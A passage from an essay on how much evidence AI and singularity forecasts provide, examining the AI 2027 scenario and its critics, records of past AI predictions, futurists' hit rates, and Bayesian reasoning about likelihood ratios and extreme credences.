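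The team wrote the scenario in stages, using trends, war games and comments from outside readers. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. AI takes over coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The story has two endings, and whether the AI kills everyone depends on government policy.

*AI 2027* makes a weaker claim about its date than its title suggests. In a comment on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of the scenario's authors quoted a footnote from its front page. According to the footnote, the story is set near the team's mode, the single most likely date for AGI, and their median dates, by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, are somewhat later. The mode can come years before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

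The team also published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model extended a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long criticism of the model.

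In one version of the model, the first doubling of task length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The intervals 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … add up to 45 months, so task length becomes infinite in under four years. Hutter used the same kind of series. The total doesn't depend on the starting task length, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of human work would also reach infinity after 45 months.

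titotal then fitted two curves to the same past data. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached tasks of a few months. The data couldn't choose between them, so the forecast depended heavily on which curve the authors found plausible.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) rejects most of the criticism but accepts several mistakes. The team paid titotal $500 for finding them. Fixing one bug pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including those from a second critic, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

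The team stood by faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length, which steady doubling would never reach. If such an AI is possible, this is a reason to expect the doublings to speed up at some point, but it doesn't show when, or that 10% is the right figure.

titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or data behind it. The team replied that everyone already acts on some guess. A student who ignores AI when deciding whether to spend years at law school is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. They compared the scenario to military war games about Taiwan, which can't predict a war but can leave planners less surprised by one. That is a good defence of writing scenarios. It gives no reason to raise the probability of the one they wrote, because armies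 also rehearse wars that they think unlikely.

How much the model adds to a forecast depends on where its numbers came from. Lifland acknowledged in a forum discussion that he had probably fitted some of them to his existing beliefs, although the modelling had also changed those beliefs and helped move Kokotajlo's estimate to 2028. For a reader who already gives weight to the two men's opinions, the model is therefore mostly the same evidence. However, a stranger was able to find a nine-month error in the model because the team had published its code, and a rumour that clever people expect AGI soon can't be checked that way.

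### Marking the predictions for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the first part of the story with what happened. The team estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
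| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The team got 65% by averaging by category, so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of fifteen in total, would not dominate. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A team member later wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario's prediction and that the company's value was now about on trend.

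Others graded the predictions differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the mid-2025 predictions "remarkably close", partly because it credited Anthropic's Opus 4.1 model with 80% on the software test, where the team had recorded 74.5%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027’s schedule* was less favourable. Some claims can't be graded, and a commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can yet measure whether a model is "aligned" the way they can measure a test score.

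At 65% of the predicted pace, the story's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team revised those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation doesn't test whether the jump will happen, because it assumes that it will and changes only the timing.

The results for 2025 support the singularity claim only if they were more likely with a runaway feedback loop coming than without one. Most of them concern a period before AI does most of the research, and somebody who expected AGI without an explosion could have made much the same predictions for that year. Suppose results this close to the scenario had a 30% chance if a singularity was coming and a 20% chance if it wasn't. A reader who had put the probability of a singularity at 10% would then multiply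 the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to about 14%. The same results could justify a much larger change in her view of how soon AI will write most software.

The predictions also overlap. A company's value depends partly on its revenue, so good news about both is less than two independent pieces of evidence. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* describes the same double counting with technical results. Someone whose theory of AI failed to predict that one method of steering language models would work shouldn't lose confidence in the theory again each time a similar method works.

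The prediction closest to the feedback loop was about how much AI speeds up AI research, and progress there was behind pace, mainly because AI Futures Project's starting estimate was too high. The team explained that it made that estimate, for early 2025, before a trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. An Anthropic survey later found that the company's technical staff thought AI doubled their coding output, but coding is only part of research, and a shortage of computing power can hold up the rest. Even so, the team reported slightly earlier expected dates in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

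The scenario's popularity is almost no evidence of its accuracy. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview about it, all before anyone could check its predictions. Lively writing and well-known authors would have attracted about as many people to a scenario that later failed. The size of the audience therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a reader who has already counted the graded predictions has no reason to count it as further evidence.

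### When belief attracts money

Stories also change what people do. In his 2019 book *Narrative Economics*, the economist Robert Shiller argued that popular stories help to drive booms and slumps, and he borrowed a model of epidemics to describe how they spread. Let S be the number of people who haven't yet heard a story and I the number who are telling it. Then:

change in I = c × S × I − f × I

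Here c measures how easily the story passes from person to person, and f measures how quickly people lose interest. The story spreads as long as c × S is greater than f. Truth doesn't appear in the formula, though it could affect c or f. A false story that spreads widely can still make people buy houses or stop spending. Shiller suggested that fear of losing jobs to machines helped deepen the Depression of the 1930s.

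In the sociology of expectations, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise about a new technology turns into a requirement. Researchers promise a result to win support, funders and managers put it on their agendas, and soon a company that ignores it risks falling behind its rivals. Expecting rivals to act on the promise is enough to make a company act on it too, even if it isn't sure the promise is true.

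Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore extrapolated the growth in the number of components on a chip, and the industry later built the expected pace into shared plans, which gave every manufacturer a target and a reason to fear missing it. Thorstad cites an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity, so keeping up the pace took ever more money and labour. Belief in the trend helped to attract them, but it didn't make the next improvement any easier to find.

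The singularity story has also attracted money, some of it through people who were trying to warn against AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, so "more than anyone" should be discounted somewhat, but his specific claims concern funding and decisions, which leave records.

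A forecaster who wants to account for a story's effect on investment should look at investment directly. Suppose that a singularity has a 15% chance if investment in AI is high and a 5% chance if it is low, and that without the story, high investment has a 40% chance. The overall probability of a singularity is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5% = 9%. If the story raises the chance of high investment to 70%, the probability rises to 12%. Once the accounts show that investment is high, the probability is 15%, whether or not anyone told the story.

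The sprinkler example applies here too. If the story affects the outcome only through investment, it provides no further evidence once the forecaster knows the investment. A forecaster who moves to 15% after seeing the spending, and then adjusts again for the story (which alone would move the estimate from 9% to 12%, multiplying the odds by about 1.4), ends at nearly 20% and has counted one cause twice. Similarly, an investor who says she put in her money because a singularity is near adds little to the spending figures, unless she has separate evidence about the technology.

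A company's value also depends more on belief than its revenue does, because value largely reflects what investors expect, while revenue comes from customers paying for something they can use now. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, OpenAI's revenue was ahead of them and its value was behind. If enthusiasm for the story had been the main cause of OpenAI's growth, its value would more likely have been ahead and its revenue behind.

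Even well-measured investment bears on some steps of the forecast more than others. It can bring AGI sooner by paying for computers and researchers, but it doesn't change how much harder research gets as it advances.

### When warnings work

A prediction can also lead people to act in ways that make it fail. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, described this opposite effect too. *AI 2027* was published in the hope that readers would help to avoid the scenario's worse ending. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read it, but a forecast should change only if the government then acts.

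With the numbers above, a warning that cuts the chance of high investment from 40% to 20% lowers the probability of a singularity from 9% to 7%. If investment turns out to be high anyway, the probability is 15% regardless of the warning. A law that limits how fast companies may automate their research needs its own estimate, because it could slow AI even if investment stays high. A warning can also encourage what it warns against. One commenter in the dispute over *AI 2027* feared that its story of a race between America and China would help those who want to race harder.

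Sceptical stories also have consequences. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government's research council that AI had failed to live up to its promises, and Britain cut most of its university funding for the field. Progress there then slowed, partly because Lighthill had called it disappointing. A later sceptic who cites that slump as proof that AI tends to stall is citing a result that scepticism helped produce.

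These effects make it harder to learn from a forecast that fails. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread the date. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never great. If governments slow AI down and no singularity arrives, those who predicted one could say that the warnings worked. To make that claim testable, they would have to state in advance which policy would slow progress, by how much, and in which published figures the slowdown should appear.

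## Whether the stories would be told anyway: the record of past predictions

The case against counting repeated stories as evidence depends on how likely people would be to tell them if no singularity were coming. The sceptic's figure of 0.8 was a guess, and the history of AI forecasting allows a slightly better one, because for decades people predicted machines that didn't arrive. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. These predictions concern when AGI will arrive, so they test the first step of a singularity forecast but barely test the later ones.

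### Always about twenty years away

The best-known study of these predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), used a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 could be read as giving a date. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Few forecasters had named a year by which they gave AI a 50% chance, so Armstrong used the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey. Midpoints could put a forecast of AI "in about 100 years" fifty years later than one of AI "within 100 years", even though the two forecasters may mean much the same thing.

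Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. A common explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work look important, but far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

The popular "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from their own deaths, also fits the record poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law were true, older forecasters should also expect shorter waits. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same data, shows almost no correlation between age and expected wait (−0.017). These data therefore don't support dismissing the singularity as wishful thinking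 by ageing forecasters who hope to avoid death.

The clustering of predictions at about twenty years away is more awkward for believers. If forecasters were tracking an event with a fixed date, the expected wait should shrink by a year every year, but AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 gave broadly similar waits. That looks like habit, but a person who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year would also always put the median date twenty years away. Most of the predictions were also made within about twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for a shift to show.

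### A misread column

The study became famous for finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had eight columns for how the forecaster had reached the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label was applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, and the paper gave these same numbers for "experts" and "non-experts".

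The label apparently meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the forecaster's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what people actually worked on:

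| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The samples are tiny, with only six people in each of the last two groups. The gap between groups could mean that AGI researchers know something the others don't, or that people who expect AGI soon are the ones who choose to work on it. Either way, the data no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference to a forecast, though they also don't show that the experts are right.

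The wrong result had circulated for four years before it was corrected. Armstrong presented it in a 2012 forum post, *AI timeline predictions*, where one reader concluded that he should ignore everyone's AI timeline predictions as "pure noise". Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) then repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. A sceptic who found the claim in all three places would still have seen evidence from only one column of one spreadsheet.

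After the correction, predictions still cluster at about twenty years away. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" continued to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

### What scientists said when somebody asked

Early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, and some of them deserved it. Open Philanthropy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's recollection that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Some of McCarthy's contemporaries believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. The cleaned-up dataset contains six public predictions from before 1980, and in all six the predicted wait was shorter than the dataset's median of thirty years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the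 median would have been 1.6%.

But these predictions came from people who chose to speak. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the answers to a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they divided roughly evenly between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The year 2022 has since passed, but the respondents who said "more than 50 years" could still be right.

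The later data show a similar gap between people who volunteer a forecast and people who are asked for one. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar groups. About half of the surveys gave dates about a decade later than the statements, and the rest roughly matched them. People with a surprising view have more reason to publish it. Anyone who judges expert opinion by the stories in circulation will therefore tend to think experts expect AGI sooner than they actually do.

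### When a deadline passes

Good's date of 2000 and Henry Adams's of 2025 have both passed. Failed predictions like these are weaker evidence against the event ever happening than they seem.

Until AGI arrives, every forecast of its arrival date fails once that date passes. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data would have failed whether AGI arrives in 2035 or never, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

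The years that passed without an intelligence explosion do count as evidence against one. Suppose that in 1966 a reader gave a 20% chance to an explosion by 2000, a 30% chance to a later one, and a 50% chance to there never being one. When 2000 arrived without an explosion, only the last two possibilities remained, and her credence that one would ever happen should have fallen from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%. She should have ended at 37.5% whether one person or twenty had predicted an explosion by 2000, because its absence is a single fact.

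A missed date also weakens the case for the event if the forecaster got both from the same method. Good's argument that a machine could design a better machine doesn't mention a date, so it is as strong or weak now as it was in 1966. Adams got his singularity and his date from the same extrapolation, which Fisher and Severini trace back to 1904, so when the date failed, his reason for expecting the event failed too. If a singularity did begin in 2030, Adams would have missed by only five years in more than a century, but that would be luck, because he had started from coal.

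Milestones that AI has already reached show how forecasters err in both directions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so they were right that a computer would do it but wrong about the date by almost thirty years. Anyone who concluded in 1970 from their failed prediction that computers would never do it made a worse mistake than they did.

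Some sceptics did make that kind of mistake. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might be too bored with chess to play. Deep Blue, however, could only play chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, nineteen years later. Even a well-informed commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post was too cautious, expecting computers to win at Go by about 2030.

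Other sceptics did well. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet McCarthy, Michie and others in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he collected in 1978. He lost to a program in 1989. Levy was right because he bet only on the next ten years and did not claim that computers would never win. Armstrong and colleagues also judged the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early attack on AI "very prescient", and compared it with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name. A sensible person at the time would have trusted the workshop's organisers over Dreyfus, an outsider, but the organisers turned out to be badly wrong.

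Sceptical predictions are harder to count because many have no date. Wang and Potter's 257 predictions include the claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. *AI timeline predictions* notes that people in the early days of computing were very willing to call AI impossible, but such a claim can't be plotted by date, and nothing can refute it until somebody builds the machine. One remedy is to extract a smaller claim that events could test. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match a human mind, because a formal system can't prove certain true statements about itself. Armstrong and colleagues took from this the testable prediction that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AI, though that is far from what Lucas was arguing.

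### Scoring the futurists

Steven Pinker listed only imagined futures that never arrived, such as domed cities and jet-packs. Several people have since tried to count both the predictions that came true and those that did not.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes asking a research firm, Arb, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation based on how entertaining they were. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and ignored their fiction. It marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. "Difficult" means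 a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions | About technology alone | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover. Heinlein's correct predictions included the absence of time travel. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, sums up Arb's verdict as "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

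All three writers did worse when a prediction involved the economy or culture as well as technology. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves Asimov with 12 right out of 37, Clarke with 44 out of 110 and Heinlein with 5 out of 26. A singularity forecast is partly this kind of prediction, because it concerns how fast laboratories, factories and whole industries would change.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written. Of those he could score properly, Patrick Dixon was the most accurate at 10%. Kurzweil got 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several others had written too vaguely to score. Luu thought most of the futurists had only a "cocktail party" grasp of their subjects and applied one big idea, usually exponential growth, to everything.

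Dixon's correct predictions often rested on bad reasoning. He predicted that people would back up their data online, but he thought they would have to because a hard disk would fill thousands of floppies. He ignored the tapes and larger removable disks already on sale. Luu suspected that hits like this were coincidences. A forecaster can also build a reputation on such hits, because someone who makes 500 predictions with 4% accuracy has 20 successes to advertise.

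Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who scores his predictions. Supporters credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, counting 115 as correct and 12 as off by a year or two. Luu checked the same list and got 7%. In a 2013 project, volunteers assessed his 1999 predictions about 2009 and found about as many true as false. A 2020 follow-up on his predictions for 2019 found almost three false for every true one.

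Whether a prediction counts as correct depends partly on how its wording is read. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked him wrong because the lines leading up to the prediction were about elderly people retiring to the Moon, which implied mass travel. A reader objected that Sputnik went up eight years later. The word "singularity" is even more ambiguous. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* maintained that a slow singularity was already under way, and a commenter describing the same world replied that there was plainly no singularity at all.

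Luu and Karnofsky also chose different people. Luu wanted some accurate forecasters for comparison and picked them from memory, which he admits could bias the result. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored about 50% on nine predictions mostly five to ten years ahead, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw how important the web browser would become. They all knew their field in detail. This gives some support for listening to people inside AI companies about the next few years, though Microsoft's later chief executive Steve Ballmer was in just as good a position to judge and said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share.

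The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in Luu's review, with 23 wins from 23 bets, mostly against other people's rash claims. He won a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, though Britain left a month after the deadline. Luu points out that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is nearly certain. Caplan's record is a good reason to distrust the people he bets against, but if a singularity were coming, a forecaster using his method would have a perfect score until shortly before it happened.

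### Turning the record into ratios

In each of the five decades from the 1950s to the 1990s, somebody published a prediction of human-level AI within about 25 years, and none of these predictions came true. This suggests that people make such predictions whether or not human-level AI is near. A standard correction for small samples adds one case of each kind to the five out of five, which puts the chance of seeing such a prediction when human-level AI is not near at 6/7, or 86%. Even if a prediction were certain to appear when human-level AI is near, the likelihood ratio would be 7/6, or about 1.17. That would raise a reader's estimate of the chance of human-level AI within 25 years from 10% to at most 11.5%.

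Even that figure is uncertain, because a commenter who redrew Armstrong's 2012 chart noticed a gap in predictions between about 1978 and 1994. Vinge's column on the singularity appeared in 1983, but if the 1980s are still counted as a decade without predictions, the estimate falls to 5/7 and the ceiling rises to 1.4, which puts her probability at 13.5%. The sceptic's invented 0.8 lies between the two estimates. The five decades also aren't five independent cases, because Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each made predictions in more than one of them.

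The ratio also depends on how the reader got the forecast. All six public predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, and all six were wrong. With the same correction, a volunteered forecast of that kind had a 7/8 chance of appearing anyway, so its ratio is at most 1.14. In Michie's poll, by contrast, only a little over a quarter of the scientists gave a date that had passed by 2015. If the reader had picked one of them at random and heard "twenty years", the ratio could have been almost 4, enough to raise her probability from 10% to about 30%. That figure generously assumes that every scientist would have given the same answer if AGI really had been near. Still, a forecast that most of the people asked did not give can be much stronger evidence than a volunteered one.

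Futurists' hit rates are harder to convert into likelihood ratios. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for a writer's endorsement is hits divided by misses, divided by the odds that predictions of that kind come true in general. Asimov's difficult predictions had a hit-to-miss ratio of 10 to 11. If a tenth of comparable ideas came true (odds of 1 to 9), his endorsement had a likelihood ratio of about 8. If three tenths did, it was about 2. Under the same two assumptions, Heinlein's 1 to 16 gives about 0.6 or 0.15. Taken literally, these ratios mean that his endorsement was evidence against an idea, but he probably just picked wilder ideas than Asimov did. Nobody has measured how often comparable ideas come true, and the rate for ideas like a singularity, which resembles hardly anything on these lists, could be far from both guesses.

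It also matters which predictions survive in the record. AI Impacts cut the 95 dated predictions to 65, removing duplicates, repeated statements by the same person and some entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. It also removed survey results, because the original database had counted a whole survey as one prediction, the same as a single journalist's remark. Outside such databases, people mostly remember the forecasts that now look brilliant or ridiculous.

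All of these decades belong to one world, whose outcome we don't know yet. If a singularity arrives in 2040, then Good told his story in a world where one was coming, and so did everyone who retold it. The failures so far show how readily people predict AGI when it is more than 25 years away, but not how readily they would predict it in a world where it never comes. The sceptic needs that second figure to argue that there will be no singularity at all. The sceptics' own stories have the same difficulty. People declared AI impossible in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was certainly not close, but it is still disputed whether it will ever arrive.

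## How fast a credence may approach certainty

The record of past predictions gives a published AI forecast a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.17, so hearing one barely changes a reader's credence. But if she multiplies her odds by 1.17 for every forecast she hears, about forty-five forecasts will raise her credence from 10% to 99%. She can catch this mistake by examining each ratio. She can also check how her credence has changed over time, because the rules of probability limit how a sensible credence can approach 0 or 1.

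### Seven milestones and nine abilities

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace opinions about the singularity with a measurement. They listed nine categories of ability, including problem-solving, learning, creativity and "proactivity" (the initiative to find interesting problems). They started each category at even odds and used Bayes' rule to update it on seven milestones. These were Deep Blue's chess victory, a DeepMind program's mastery of the Atari game Breakout, AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol, the self-taught Go program AlphaZero, the poker program Libratus, EQP's 1996 proof of an open mathematical conjecture, and Watson's 2011 win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

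These are milestones, not stories. A computer's victory over Kasparov was an event that might not have happened, and a retelling of Good's argument is much weaker evidence. But the arithmetic works the same way for both. Lara and colleagues printed the credences without the likelihood ratios, which a reader can recover by turning each credence into odds and dividing by the odds before it. For problem-solving, this gives:

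| Milestone | Credence afterwards | Odds in favour | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Deep Blue | 0.85 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Atari program | 0.95775 | 22.7 | 4 |
| AlphaGo | 0.99227 | 128 | 5.7 |
| AlphaZero | 0.99914 | 1,162 | 9 |
| Libratus | 0.99985 | 6,666 | 5.7 |
| EQP | 0.999997 | 333,332 | 50 |

Only the last ratio is very large, but multiplied together they turn even odds into near-certainty. A reader who started at even odds and multiplied by a ratio of 2 for each retelling of a singularity story would pass a credence of 0.999997 at the nineteenth retelling.

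The ratios rest on the researchers' judgement. Nobody measured how often such milestones would occur in a world where AGI never arrives. Each ratio also looks like a chosen probability divided by one minus that probability: 5.7 is 0.85/0.15, 4 is 0.8/0.2, 9 is 0.9/0.1 and 50 is close to 0.98/0.02. That would be right only if a milestone's probability with AGI ahead and its probability without AGI had to add up to 1, but they don't have to. Engineers could well have built a champion chess computer in either world. If each milestone had a 95% chance with AGI ahead and an 80% chance without it, the ratio would be about 1.19, and six such milestones would raise a credence in AGI from 50% to 74%.

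The calculation also treats the milestones as independent. Five of the six milestones in the table are games, and DeepMind built three of the five winning programs. Lara and colleagues let Deep Blue stand for chess and similar games because they knew that more evidence of one kind brings diminishing returns. But they counted AlphaGo and AlphaZero separately, although AlphaZero's success was much less surprising after AlphaGo's. If the five games count as one milestone with a ratio of 9, they raise the credence only to 90%. The list also contains no failures. Including tasks that AI still couldn't do in 2019 would have lowered the credence.

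Finally, Lara and colleagues averaged their credences for the nine abilities, got 0.834, and concluded that AGI had an 83% chance of arriving. But an average is the wrong summary if AGI needs all nine abilities. Two of them stayed at 0.5 because no milestone was relevant to them, and a third reached only 0.6. Multiplying all nine credences, as if the abilities were independent, gives about 0.14. The abilities probably aren't independent, so the right figure could be higher, but it can't exceed 0.5, the lowest of the nine credences. Averaging also hides a missing ability, since the average would still be 0.78 if proactivity were impossible for a machine.

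Even if the 83% estimate were sound, it would apply only to the first step of a singularity forecast. Lara and colleagues assumed that an AGI could copy itself and that nobody could keep it secret, and they did not estimate whether progress would then accelerate.

### Credences of zero and one

A person who is already certain can't learn anything about the matter. If her credence in a claim is 1, Bayes' rule gives:

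P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 1 / [P(E | H) × 1 + P(E | not H) × 0] = 1

Under Bayes' rule, a credence of 1 stays at 1 after any evidence that the claim allows, and a credence of 0 stays at 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended reserving 1 for logical truths, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and 0 for contradictions, such as 2 + 2 = 5. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650 begging it to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would have left a one-in-a-million chance that the moon is made of green cheese, so that astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could change his mind.

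People who call the singularity inevitable or impossible break the rule against credences of 0 or 1 if they mean it literally. But a reader can obey the rule and still be very hard to persuade. At 0.999997, she would need contrary evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 333,000 to 1 to return to even odds. Three independent negative results, each with a ratio of 20 to 1, would leave her at about 98%. If she had reached 0.999997 by counting copies of the same narrative as new evidence, that mistake would be the reason three good grounds for doubt barely changed her mind.

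### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A probability that comes out of a calculation is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences for extreme probabilities. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. The argument supplies P(X | A), but what a reader wants is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

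In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

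Ord and colleagues were concerned with tiny risks, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, but they pointed out that the same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Take the credence of 0.999997 for problem-solving. A reader who is 90% sure that the calculation is sound, and would otherwise give even odds, should have a credence of 95%. If she is 99% sure, it should be 99.5%. The calculation alone can't give her more confidence than she has in its soundness, and anything above that comes from what she would believe without it.

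Mistakes in published work are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get the dose of a drug wrong in about 1–2% of cases. One estimate is that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, but many flawed papers aren't bad enough to retract.

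Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying three probabilities: that its background theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. Lara and colleagues' theory is Bayes' rule, which is hard to fault. Their calculations contain at least one apparent slip, because the credence for creativity falls from 0.999945 to 0.99982 after EQP even though no milestone counted against anything. Replacing the first figure with 0.99945 would fit the rest of the column. The model is the weak part, because it includes the ratios and the assumption of independence. If we invent probabilities of 99% for the theory, 30% for the model and 98% for the calculations, the whole argument has a 29% chance of being sound. If the reader's credence would be 50% were the argument unsound, her 0.999997 becomes about 65%.

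A second argument can reduce the uncertainty caused by a possible flaw in the first if the two could fail separately. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

### What a forecaster can expect to believe later

A coherent forecaster's expected future credence, averaged over everything she might learn, equals her present credence. This is called the martingale property. The reader from the earlier example starts at 10% and thinks that people would tell a certain story with 80% probability if a singularity were coming and 40% if it weren't. She therefore has a 44% chance of hearing it (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4). Hearing it would raise her credence to 18.2%, and not hearing it would lower it to 3.6%. The weighted average is 0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6%, which is 10%.

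If hearing a story about AI raises a reader's credence in a singularity, not hearing one must lower it. A reader whose credence rises a little with every article about runaway AI, but never falls in a month without one, is breaking this rule.

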